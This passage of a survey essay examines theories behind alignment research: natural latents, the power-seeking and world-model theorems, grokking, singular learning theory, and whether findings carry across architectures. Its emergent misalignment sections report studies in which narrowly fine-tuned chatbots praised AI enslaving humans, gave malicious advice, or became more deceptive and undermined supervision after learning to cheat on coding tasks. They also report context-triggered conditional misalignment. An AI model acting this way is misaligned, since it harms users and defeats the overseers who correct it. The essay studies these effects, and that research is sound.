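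Two agents may both model the world accurately and still divide it up differently. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine emphasised that theories with identical predictions can have completely different contents. If people and an AI differed like this, people might be unable to express a goal in terms the AI could use.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when this can't happen. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with *latents*, quantities in a model that nobody observes directly. Alice wants a guarantee that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could work out hers, whatever latent Bob uses.

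She has this guarantee if and only if her latent meets two conditions. *Mediation* means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent. *Redundancy* means that we can work out the latent from either variable alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions *natural*.

Suppose someone tosses a coin and writes the result on two cards, then rolls a die for each card and adds that number. One card might read "heads, 4" and the other "heads, 1". The coin toss is a natural latent because we can learn it from either card, and once we know it, seeing one card doesn't help us predict the other. Bob may prefer a more complicated latent, such as the toss together with the first die roll, but we can still work out the toss from it. If Alice adopted Bob's latent, she would lose her guarantee, because Bob might use only the toss, and nobody can work out a die roll from that.

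In the general case, Bob's latent explains the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, so everything they have in common must pass through it. A redundant latent is something they have in common, so Bob's latent must determine it. Only a redundant latent is guaranteed to be determined by Bob's latent whichever one he chooses, because he could choose X₁ itself, or X₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of each of them, which is what redundancy means.

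Real cases rarely meet the theorem's conditions exactly, but the theorem still holds approximately when the errors are small. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 tosses of a coin with unknown bias. A batch's median is heads if more than half its tosses came up heads. The two medians nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair. Given one batch, the uncertainty about the other's median averages 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

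Temperature is a more useful example. In a gas at equilibrium, a thermometer gives the same reading anywhere in the container. Once we know the temperature, measuring the molecules in one corner gives us practically no more information about those in another. Scientists from another planet who could predict the gas as well as we can, and explain how its parts are related, would need the information we call temperature.

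Natural latents don't always exist. The heights of two sisters are related, but neither height alone reveals the mixture of genes and upbringing that makes them similar. Two experts could predict such heights equally well using different concepts. We don't yet know whether the concepts that matter most for alignment, such as honesty or a person's interests, are more like temperature or the causes of height.

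The conditions are hard for an LLM and a person to meet. The two don't make the same predictions about most things, and nobody has established that an LLM's internal variables account for all the connections between the things it describes. Even where the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. That translation could be a very complicated function of the whole network, and the agents would still need to find out which words refer to which latents, as Wentworth and Lorell note. They do cite experiments in which different networks developed similar internal representations as a sign that concepts often converge in practice.

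### Wide scope and little content

A theorem can cover every agent because it captures something important about agency, or because it claims almost nothing. Richens and colleagues explain that the *good regulator theorem* of 1970 shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best controller always responds to the same situation in the same way. People often cite the theorem as proof that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. But its inventors counted this fixed response as a model, so a heater that is always on would contain a model of the weather in a place where the cold never varies.

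Shah's utility functions are an even clearer case, because they fit every possible agent and so exclude no behaviour. The theorems become informative only with more restrictive premises, which fewer systems satisfy. For each theorem, the table lists an expectation it would contradict and the conditions under which it would do so.

| Result | Expectation it contradicts | What must be true of the system |
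|---|---|---|
| Money pump | An agent can have circular preferences and lose nothing by them | It cares about what it owns, acts on its preferences and accepts each trade as it comes |
| Power-seeking | Only a goal that mentions survival gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown | It behaves optimally, and staying on leaves it more places to end up |
| Causal models | An agent can adapt to any change by relying on correlations | It makes nearly optimal decisions after changes to any part of its environment |
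| World models | An agent can succeed at long goals without information about what its actions lead to | It does well at a wide range of long goals in an environment it can observe fully |
| Natural latents | Two equally good predictors may have nothing in common internally | They agree about two parts of the world, and a natural latent connects those parts |

These expectations were all plausible, and serious researchers have held several of them, so the theorems are informative, though people often conclude more from them than they prove. For instance, the power-seeking theorem contradicts the view that only a machine with human instincts could have a reason to avoid shutdown, but it doesn't imply that the next LLM will try to avoid it.

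A new architecture can't refute a valid proof, but it can produce systems that don't satisfy the premises, and only experiments can establish whether they do. Some premises are easier to check than others. METR already measures something close to success at long goals, although its tasks aren't the kind that appear in the proof. Researchers can also easily compare two systems' predictions. Optimal behaviour is much harder to check, because nobody knows the optimal policy in any complicated environment.

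## Explanations of single findings in present models

Researchers learned much of what they know about trained networks by trying to explain unexpected results from individual experiments. They have studied two such results especially closely: grokking, which occurs in tiny networks that do arithmetic, and emergent misalignment, which occurs in chatbots.

### Grokking

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported that some small networks learn a rule long after they seem to have finished learning. The researchers trained a small transformer on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 7 + 8 = 3 on a 12-hour clock. For one task, division modulo 97, they trained the network on half of the possible problems and tested it on the other half.

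Within 1,000 training steps the network answered nearly all its training problems correctly, but it did badly on the others, so it had only memorised. Its accuracy on the other problems barely improved until about step 100,000, then climbed to nearly perfect after about a million steps. Power and colleagues called this late jump *grokking*. Developers often stop training when accuracy on new problems stops improving, so many would have stopped long before the jump.

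In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how such a network does its sums. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The trained network treats each number as an angle, as on a clock face with 113 hours, and combines the angles with an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

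Here *a* and *b* are the numbers to add, and *w* is 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*. The network then gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). For 100 + 20 the correct answer is 7. Since 120 − 7 = 113, the angle is a whole number of turns and the score is 1.

With only one value of *k*, some wrong answer always scores 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. But different wrong answers score this high for different values of *k*. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely added up the scores for five values, and only the correct answer scores highly on all five. The network failed when they removed these five components from its calculations, but it still worked when they removed everything else.

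They could then follow this circuit, the part of the network that carries out the calculation, through training. The network first memorised the training problems, then gradually built the circuit while still relying on memory. Accuracy on new problems jumped only at the end, when the memorised answers had faded. The fading depended on *weight decay*, a common training setting that constantly shrinks every weight a little.

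Later that year Vikrant Varma, Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a reason why a network would stop using memorised answers that already work. Training with weight decay favours circuits that give confident answers with small weights, which they call *efficient*. A circuit that memorises needs more weight for each additional example, while a circuit that calculates the answer needs the same weight however many examples there are. The memorising circuit develops first because it is faster to learn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorising needs 1 unit of weight per example and calculating needs 2,000 units in total. A network with 3,800 training examples will eventually switch to calculating, while one with 1,000 will keep its memorised answers.

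This account implies a critical amount of data, here 2,000 examples, and Varma and colleagues used it to predict effects that nobody had reported. If a network that has already grokked continues training on far fewer examples than the critical number, it should go back to memorising and lose its accuracy on new problems, which they called *ungrokking*. The strength of the weight decay should hardly affect how much accuracy it loses. Near the critical number neither circuit has a clear advantage, so a network might improve late but only partly. Their experiments confirmed these predictions.

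Ngo had asked for this kind of success from expected utility theory, and it came from an account of small networks doing arithmetic. A theory can evidently make surprising and correct predictions even if it covers very little.

Researchers soon found the limits of this explanation. Also in 2023, Tanishq Kumar and colleagues produced grokking without any weight decay, in a network that learned a polynomial. In their explanation, the network first fits the data while its internal features hardly change, and only later learns better features. The efficiency account requires a pressure towards small weights, and a general rule that needs smaller weights than memorising but takes longer to learn. Without that pressure it predicts no grokking, so Kumar's network must have grokked for another reason. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that a small change to a transformer's attention, the mechanism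 that lets it draw on other parts of the text, can make it use a different circuit for addition.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) cites several mathematical models of how networks learn modular arithmetic. It lists the sines and cosines found in these networks' circuits among the experimental discoveries that have stimulated new theory.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

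In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found by accident that training a chatbot on a narrow task can change its general behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The model then also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it gave malicious advice. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. In another version of the training data, the user asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class. The code had the same flaws, but the wider misbehaviour didn't appear.

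Betley and colleagues called the effect *emergent misalignment*, and other teams have since produced it in many ways. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and every dataset caused the effect. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. The effect also appeared in OpenAI's o3-mini after reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers.

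The effect doesn't need a large model either. Wang and colleagues report that Edward Turner and colleagues reproduced it in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights, and that a model with 14 billion gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned four open models from three families on bad medical, legal and security advice in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates on questions outside the training subject of 26.8% after bad medical advice, 34.5% after bad financial advice and 27.3% after bad advice about sports.

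The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the teams used different questions and different definitions of misalignment. Another LLM usually grades the answers, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the rate shifts substantially when a different LLM grades the same answers or the researchers change the threshold. The usual measure also doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of capability. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect was sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, and describes it as much more brittle than earlier work suggests.

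That sensitivity matters for claims that the misalignment can be reversed. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on secure code, and its misalignment almost disappeared within 35 training steps. *An Emergent Mirage* also reported very fast recovery at first, but attributed it largely to a difference in answer length. After the researchers matched the lengths, models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. So although the effect is well established in many models, its strength and permanence are less clear.

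### Villains learned from text

Wang and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to the characters that a model learns to imitate. An LLM is pretrained on text by and about all kinds of people, including villains. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad medical advice. When fine-tuning rewards such advice, the model can improve quickly by writing more like a villain, and it picks up the villain's other habits too. A helpful teacher, however, would also supply insecure code to a student who asked for it, which would explain why fine-tuning on insecure code requested for a security class did not cause misalignment.

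The researchers tested the idea with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into many separate features. They examined 2.1 million features, picked out the 1,000 that had grown most active after fine-tuning, and narrowed these to the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. When they added it to the activity of the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers. When they subtracted it from the activity of misaligned models, the bad behaviour declined. Many of the other nine features respond to sarcasm or satire.

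The reinforcement-learning result supports this explanation. A model that trains on written examples might copy their tone, but in reinforcement learning it receives only a score. Wang and colleagues infer that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the network already represents it. Characters such as a "bad boy" also sometimes appeared in the o3-mini models' chains of thought.

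Vetter and colleagues looked for similar features in their four open models and asked where they came from. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Strengthening randomly chosen features almost never had this effect, so the misalignment wasn't a side effect of disturbing the network. But only a fifth of the features they had selected as promising caused misalignment.

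They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the effective features and found many stories about villains and domination, as the persona explanation would suggest. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, but misalignment did appear when an LLM first turned the same content into questions and answers. The question-and-answer format, or something in machine-written prose, must therefore also contribute, and the simple persona explanation includes neither.

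### When the general solution is easier

Anna Soligo and colleagues offer a different explanation in a 2026 paper, *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*. They could train a model to give bad medical advice but behave well otherwise only by penalizing changes in its other answers. Without the penalty, training produced a generally misaligned model. This general solution fitted the training data better for a given change in the weights, and it was more stable when they disturbed the weights slightly.

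This explanation resembles the efficiency account of grokking. A model that gives bad advice everywhere has to learn only how to give it, not when. The explanation is also compatible with the persona account, because the model's familiarity with villains could explain why the general solution is easy to learn.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to find narrow solutions by varying the learning schedule, but found no strong case in which a model fitted the training data equally well and behaved better in general. One would expect this if narrow solutions are hard to reach, though other training methods might still find them.

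The explanation predicts that if the training data also include good answers in other subjects, a model should learn narrow misalignment, because general misalignment would fit those answers poorly. But adding good answers may hide the general misalignment instead of removing it. Jan Dubiński and colleagues argue in a 2026 paper on conditional misalignment that common remedies can leave behind bad behaviour that appears only when a particular context triggers it.

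### Distance from the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose that the bad behaviour spreads to questions that the model already represents as similar to the training questions. They argue that the explanation needs neither villains nor a general direction of misalignment. To measure this similarity, they average the model's internal activity on the training questions before fine-tuning, then calculate how far its activity on a test question lies from that average.

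The test covered 12 combinations of model and dataset and used 822 questions from real conversations with chatbots. GPT-5.4 scored how malicious each answer was. After fine-tuning, the closer a question was to the training data, the more malicious the answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that the two orders were exactly reversed. Before fine-tuning, it averaged only −0.07.

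This is an impressive relation for something the researchers can measure before training. But they averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer where the relation was strongest, so the relation may be weaker for a single question. GPT-5.4's scores also correlated only moderately with people's (0.60). In the datasets of bad advice, the closer questions were usually more open-ended, which leaves a model more room to say something terrible. Li and colleagues found no strong link of this kind for insecure code, so open-endedness can't be the whole explanation.

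In further experiments, they found that misalignment depends on the form of the training data. When they rewrote medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the meaning, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average.

Li and colleagues also tested an earlier claim by Soligo and colleagues that models trained on different bad data develop nearly the same internal direction of misalignment. For Olmo, an open model, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical. The directions from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction from its activity reduced its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the code model's direction instead raised it to 15.3%.

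This is good evidence against a single direction that all misaligned models share. Their evidence against the villain explanation is weaker. They instructed four models to act evil and found almost no average relation between distance and maliciousness, whereas fine-tuning had produced a strong one. But the correlations varied widely, from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another. Fine-tuning might also make a model more likely to act as a villain in some contexts than in others, which would produce a relation between distance and maliciousness.

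The distance measure also fails when a question changes but its meaning hardly does. Li and colleagues added a few random word fragments to the end of questions. In the models they tested, maliciousness scores for variants of the same question differed by an average of 51 to 74 points out of 100, and distance hardly predicted these differences. A more elaborate measure did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, but they fitted it to answers from models that were already misaligned, so a developer can't use it to predict what training will do.

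### When emergent misalignment should disappear

*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute on how training shapes behaviour, describes most explanations of why LLMs fail in unfamiliar situations as "post-hoc stories" that could not have predicted the failure. But each explanation of emergent misalignment does lead to predictions that could turn out wrong, once its assumptions are stated.

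| Explanation | What it presupposes | When the effect should disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Villains learned from text | Pretraining on writing that includes malicious characters, and bad answers that such characters are likelier to give | The pretraining text contains no such characters, or the examples give an innocent reason for the bad answers |
| The general solution is easier | Bad behaviour everywhere takes a smaller change to the weights than bad behaviour in one subject, and training favours small changes | Training makes bad behaviour in other subjects costly |
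| Distance from the training data | Before fine-tuning, the model already represents the test question as similar to the training questions | The question is far from everything in the training data |

A network that has never seen human writing could meet some of these conditions but not others. Suppose developers train one from scratch on simulated worlds and then fine-tune it on a narrow harmful task. The persona explanation predicts that the harm won't spread in this way, because the network has no villains from literature to imitate. Under the ease explanation, the harm could still spread if a general change is easier to learn than a narrow one. Under the distance explanation, it would spread only to situations that the network represents as similar to the task. Such an experiment could distinguish the explanations better than one on another LLM, since all current LLMs learn from human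 writing.

Wang and colleagues have already found one limit to this explanation. Models that learned to cheat on real programming problems became more deceptive and more likely to undermine supervision, but did not become broadly misaligned by the main measure. The explanation is useful in practice even if it is incomplete. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the feature for villains became more active although the usual test still showed no misalignment. A developer could use this increase as a warning for models and data of this kind.

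### Which solution training selects

Both grokking and emergent misalignment arise because a network can fit its training data in more than one way. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) argues that alignment depends on knowing which solution training will select. Most alignment methods, including RLHF, change the data that a model learns from. Developers control only the data, and they understand little about how the data affect the model's internal structure or how that structure determines what the model does in new situations.

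Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues look for an answer in *singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed for over two decades. It applies to models in which many settings of the weights have the same effect. For instance, if a network calculates *y* = *abx* from an input *x*, only the product of the weights *a* and *b* matters, so weights of 2 and 3 give the same output as weights of 1 and 6.

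Most of the theory doesn't follow the steps of training. It uses Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability for every setting of the weights and updates it on the data. One can then compare two groups of settings that solve the task in different ways. For a solution with an average error ℓ on *n* examples, define a cost of approximately

cost = *n*ℓ + λ log *n*

where log is the natural logarithm. The solution with the lower cost is more probable. The *local learning coefficient* λ measures complexity. If weights can vary a good deal without affecting the error, λ is low. If they need precise values, it is high. In an ordinary statistical model λ is half the number of weights, so two weights would give 1. In the network *y* = *abx* it is only ½ when the correct product isn't zero, because the two weights act as one.

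Suppose a simple solution has an error of 0.50 and a λ of 20, while a more accurate but more complicated one has an error of 0.49 and a λ of 30.

| Examples | Cost of the simple solution | Cost of the accurate solution | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 638 | 697 | Simple |
| 10,000 | 5,184 | 5,176 | Accurate |
| 100,000 | 50,230 | 49,345 | Accurate |

The preference changes at about 9,100 examples. Before that, the extra complexity outweighs the better fit. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply this to a case where developers have specified exactly the behaviour they want. The intended behaviour has the lowest error, but it may be complicated because human values include many exceptions and fine distinctions. A crude rule that works on most examples could then be more probable than the intended behaviour, even though the specification is correct.

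Even an enormous dataset may not solve this, because two solutions that differ only in rare situations have very similar average errors. With a difference of 0.00001 instead of 0.01 and the same values of λ, the accurate solution becomes more probable only after about 17 million examples. The formula thus gives a reason to worry about rare failures in particular, which ordinary tests are also likely to miss.

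However, developers train networks with gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps, rather than by sampling them according to these probabilities. Some evidence suggests that the theory still helps. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which transformers first approached a general solution with a low λ and then moved to a memorising solution with a higher one, as the formula would predict if further training acts like more data. But in grokking, networks memorise first and generalise later. A theory can't explain both orders unless it accounts for how fast gradient descent can find each solution.

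AISI lists much of the missing work as open questions. It asks which few quantities would describe the state of a training run, and whether developers could measure them in time to intervene. One possibility is to combine the error with λ. AISI also asks whether λ can predict when a model's honesty changes, which would directly test how useful λ is for alignment.

### Whether experiments are enough

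Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider two objections to their programme. The first is that experiments may suffice, since machine learning has come this far with little theory of why trained networks generalise. They reply with the history of the steam engine. Engineers built the first engines by trial and error, but as pressures and temperatures rose, accidents killed people and governments investigated. Making the engines safe came to require a better understanding of thermodynamics. Similarly, nobody could run a modern nuclear power plant safely on practical experience alone. They expect advanced AI to create conditions far outside its training data, where a shallow understanding based on past results would be dangerous.

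The comparison partly supports them. A theory is most useful where experience is absent, but inspections and pressure tests also made boilers safer without a complete theory of heat. Their more specific evidence is that people can easily undo current safety fine-tuning. This shows that present methods are fragile, but researchers learned this by experiment too.

The second objection is that the links between data, structure and behaviour may be too complicated to understand, so effort would be better spent on safeguards for deployed systems and on policy. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues admit that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach, but they answer that sparse autoencoders have already found interpretable structure in large models. They also recall that the astronomer Arthur Eddington wrote in 1926 that the inside of a star seemed the least accessible place in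 the universe. Physicists later came to understand stars. But finding a feature in a network is much easier than predicting what the network will do in a new situation, as the studies of emergent misalignment illustrate.

### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues are more confident. They argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is already forming, and they call it *learning mechanics* because it describes how weights move during training, much as mechanics describes moving objects. They point to five developments:

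- simplified networks whose learning mathematicians can calculate exactly
- simpler behaviour when a network's width or depth becomes infinite in the equations
- simple laws that relate overall measurements, such as error and network size
- rules for choosing the settings of a training run
- similar behaviour in networks with different designs and data

One of their examples begins with a short calculation. Near its lowest point, suppose the error depends on one weight as ½*hx*², where *x* is the distance from the best value and *h* is the curvature. Gradient descent with a learning rate η, which sets the size of each step, changes *x* to

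(1 − η*h*)*x*

If the curvature *h* is greater than 2/η, where η is the learning rate, each step overshoots by more than the last. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. In real networks trained on all their data at every step, the curvature typically rises to about the limit and stays there. Researchers observed this in three architectures. Later theory explains how the overshooting itself pushes the weights back towards flatter regions, and its predictions of the weights' path closely match experiments.

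Other results already save developers money. With the usual settings, the best learning rate changes as a network gets wider. Theorists worked out how to rescale the settings with width so that the best rate stays nearly constant. Developers can then tune a small network and use the same learning rate for a large one. As with Newton's treatment of gravity on other planets, the theory turns a background condition, here the network's width, into a variable.

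Sceptics point out that researchers have looked for such a theory for decades, and that the networks they understand are far simpler than LLMs. Simon and colleagues reply that the successes of deep learning are recent, and that researchers can now measure every weight and test ideas quickly. They expect a full account of LLMs to take a long time, but think partial theories are already useful. The gaps are still large. An LLM's error falls along a predictable curve as developers add computing power and data, but no theory can reliably calculate the curve's steepness in advance. Evidence that different networks develop similar internal representations also depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

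If learning mechanics succeeds, it will be deep with respect to changes in width, depth, learning rate and data, as long as future systems are still neural networks that learn by gradient descent. Simon and colleagues expect it to fail for many small or handcrafted networks, which may include some that grok. Reinforcement learning will need further work because a model's actions affect the data it learns from. Both Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues and AISI treat this problem as unsolved.

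Even within its range, the theory will describe quantities such as error and curvature, not properties such as whether a piece of advice is malicious. Simon and colleagues expect interpretability to connect the two, as biology connects physics to psychology. They also favour accurate predictions of average behaviour over guarantees about the worst case. A developer might therefore know a model's overall error rate in advance without knowing whether the model would sabotage its supervisors once in a million conversations.

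## Testing a result against a change of architecture

A theory of how neural networks learn would be of little use if the most dangerous future AI worked differently. Nearly all current LLMs are transformers, but researchers have built language models with other architectures, and AI systems may one day design their own successors. Anyone relying on a finding about LLMs needs to ask how different a system could be before the finding no longer holds.

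### From a larger transformer to no neural network

People who worry about a change of architecture often use the term broadly, and may mean a new network design, a new way of training, or a machine with no neural network. The table orders these changes roughly from small to large.

| What changes | Example | What might no longer hold |
|---|---|---|
| Size or layout | A transformer with 24 layers instead of 12 | A finding about what layer 8 does |
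| Network design | A recurrent network in place of a transformer | An explanation that depends on attention |
| Training process | Reinforcement learning in simulated worlds before any text | The idea that models learn villainy from stories |
| No gradient descent | A network whose weights another AI sets directly | The tendency of curvature to settle near a limit set by the learning rate |
| No neural network | A hand-written program that searches through possible plans | Anything about weights or internal activity |

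A result can hold under one of these changes and fail under the next. Researchers have seen the limit on curvature in three network designs, but it doesn't apply to a system that has no learning rate. The circuit for modular addition fails under a much smaller change, since slightly altering a transformer's attention can produce a different circuit. The money pump argument holds under all of these changes, as long as the system has preferences and acts on them.

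Some possible systems don't fit neatly into one row. An LLM might gain most of its abilities after release by adding to a memory bank while its weights stayed fixed. Its network design would be unchanged, but research on how training shapes the weights would not cover most of what it had learned.

### Three ways to test

The easiest test is to list the result's assumptions and remove those about the architecture. If the argument still works, the result should hold for any system that meets the remaining assumptions. This test suits theorems, whose premises are explicit. For an experiment, researchers must first explain what they saw, and they may overlook an assumption that every system so far has met.

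Researchers can also repeat the experiment on other existing architectures. This can reveal an assumption that nobody had thought of, but it provides little evidence about designs that nobody has built. It can also show that a finding is stronger in one architecture than in another. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes transformers that memorise a network of linked points and come to represent its overall layout. The result also held in Mamba, a 2023 design that reads text in order and carries forward a running state, as a recurrent network does. But when training covered only the individual links, the layout was much clearer in Mamba than in the transformer.

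The most demanding test is to use a theory to predict the result on a new architecture before repeating the experiment there. When a finding recurs in a second architecture, the two may share something that a third lacks. A theory that correctly predicts where the finding will recur, and in what form, gives a reason to expect its predictions to hold for a third.

### Belief states in transformers and recurrent networks

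One result that has been through all three tests concerns what a network must track to predict a sequence. It starts with a machine with hidden states.

Suppose a machine prints 0, then 1, then either 0 or 1 at random, and repeats this forever. It has three hidden states, one for each step. An observer who starts watching at an unknown moment gives each state a probability of 1/3. If the next digit is 1, the machine was at either the second step or the random step, and the second is twice as likely because it always prints 1. The observer therefore gives a probability of 2/3 that the random step comes next and 1/3 that the fixed 0 does. If another 1 follows, the observer knows that the next digit is 0.

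In general, the observer updates a list of probabilities η after seeing a symbol *x* according to

η′ = η*T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (η*T*⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where the table *T*⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability that the machine prints *x* and moves from one state to another, and the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one. With three hidden states, each list is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. For some machines, the points that an observer can reach form an intricate fractal.

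Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, predicted that a transformer trained on such a machine's output would contain this fractal. The residual stream is the list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to, and theirs had 64. They used linear regression to look for a flat two-dimensional slice that matched the triangle, and found the predicted fractal. It appeared gradually during training, and it was still there when they fitted the regression to 20% of the sequences and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which sequence went with which point, the pattern collapsed.

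The network also kept distinctions that it didn't need for its next prediction. In the machine above, an observer who has seen nothing and one who has seen 0 and then 1 both think 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next, but only the second knows that the digit after that will be 0. Shai and colleagues tested this with a process that has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next prediction. Distances between points in the transformer closely matched the distances between beliefs (*R*² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but only poorly matched the distances between next predictions (*R*² = 0.31).

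The result assumes that the data come from a process with hidden states, that the network was trained to predict the next symbol, that it predicts well, and that it has a residual stream. Only the last assumption concerns architecture, and the argument works without it. A good predictor must distinguish any two histories that lead to different futures. A recurrent network's only record of the past is its running state, so that state must encode these distinctions. A transformer can look back at earlier symbols, so this proof doesn't apply to it directly. The argument is therefore more secure for recurrent networks than for the transformers that Shai and colleagues studied.

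Striking out assumptions also exposes an easily missed one, that the network was trained by gradient descent. Any network that predicts well must contain the necessary information, however its weights were set, but the information need not be in a form that linear regression can find. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves one of their tasks perfectly without representing belief states linearly. The linear layout must therefore depend on how gradient descent finds solutions.

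The 2024 paper predicted the same geometry in other architectures, including Mamba, and cited an early project that had found it in recurrent networks. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) then compared transformers with three kinds of recurrent network, including the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a widely used older design. One of the processes studied needs infinitely many hidden states in an ordinary description, but quantum theory can describe it with a few numbers. Another has no finite description even in quantum theory, but a more general mathematical theory describes it with three numbers. The networks were ordinary software and used no quantum hardware. The theory predicted the exact shape to look for in each case. For transformers and LSTMs, the angles between belief states matched the predictions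 with an *R*² of 0.99 to 1.00. Untrained networks did not contain the shapes.

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports an apparent exception. On its tasks, Mamba developed the same geometry as transformers, but in the LSTM a single direction accounted for over 90% of the variation in internal activity. The theory assumes that a network predicts well, and this LSTM failed at the part of the task that requires carrying beliefs forward, so the result doesn't contradict the theory. It does show that architecture can matter indirectly, by determining whether a network learns the task at all.

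All this evidence comes from very small problems. The processes in the 2024 experiments had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, while an LLM has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Shai and colleagues note that the full set of beliefs needed for natural language wouldn't fit in a residual stream, so an LLM would have to compress it, and the theory doesn't yet cover how it would do this. They showed that the beliefs are present, but not that the network uses them to carry out the updates.

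### Features in transformers and Mamba models

Experiments on real language models have mostly repeated results across architectures without a theory this exact. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared a transformer, Pythia, with a Mamba model of similar size. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of both models, with 24,576 features per layer, and ran both models on a million words and word fragments of web text. For each Pythia feature, they searched for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most strongly with it.

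The average best correlation was 0.74. Even two copies of the same model would not match perfectly, so the researchers made the same comparison with a second Pythia trained from different random starting weights, which gave 0.76. Two sets of autoencoders trained on a single Pythia gave 0.81. Replacing the transformer with Mamba therefore lowered the correlation by only 0.02 more than a fresh training run did. The comparison may slightly overstate Mamba's similarity to Pythia, because Mamba has twice as many layers and so offers twice as many candidates for each match.

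Simple features matched best. Many of the pairs with correlations near 1 respond to a single word, a punctuation mark or a digit, while more complex features typically scored between 0.3 and 0.8. The concepts that matter for alignment, such as deception, are surely among the complex ones. Sparse autoencoders also miss some of what a network represents, and the missing features could differ more between architectures than the ones they find.

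*Towards Universality* also compared a circuit in transformers and Mamba. If "Harry Potter" appears early in a text and "Harry" appears again later, a language model tends to predict "Potter". In transformers, one attention component records which word came before each word, and a second uses that record to find what followed "Harry" last time. Mamba has no attention components. By swapping parts of its internal activity, the researchers found that it merges the two names and stores them in its running state, one word later than expected. They don't know the reason for the delay. The description "store pairs of neighbouring words and look them up" would have been right about both models, but one in terms of attention would have been right only about the transformer.

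A newer comparison is weaker, though it sounds more conclusive. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, report that 99.98% of the features in a Mamba model align with features in a small Pythia. They measured how often two features are active together, as a share of the times when at least one is active. They counted any score above 0.35 as aligned, but they chose that threshold after seeing the scores, and the best score was only 0.41. They acknowledge that they had no baseline from randomly paired features. The result is therefore compatible with strong agreement or with very little.

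Other measurements show that the overall shape of internal activity differs between architectures. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) found that Mamba models spread their internal activity more evenly over many directions than comparable transformers. In a model that mixes both designs, attention blocks concentrated the activity in one direction, and the Mamba layers after them gradually spread it out again.

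### What different networks agree about

The broadest claim of this kind is that capable networks are all approaching the same representation of the world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compared 78 vision models with different designs, training data and objectives, and found that the models that did well on more tasks had more similar representations.

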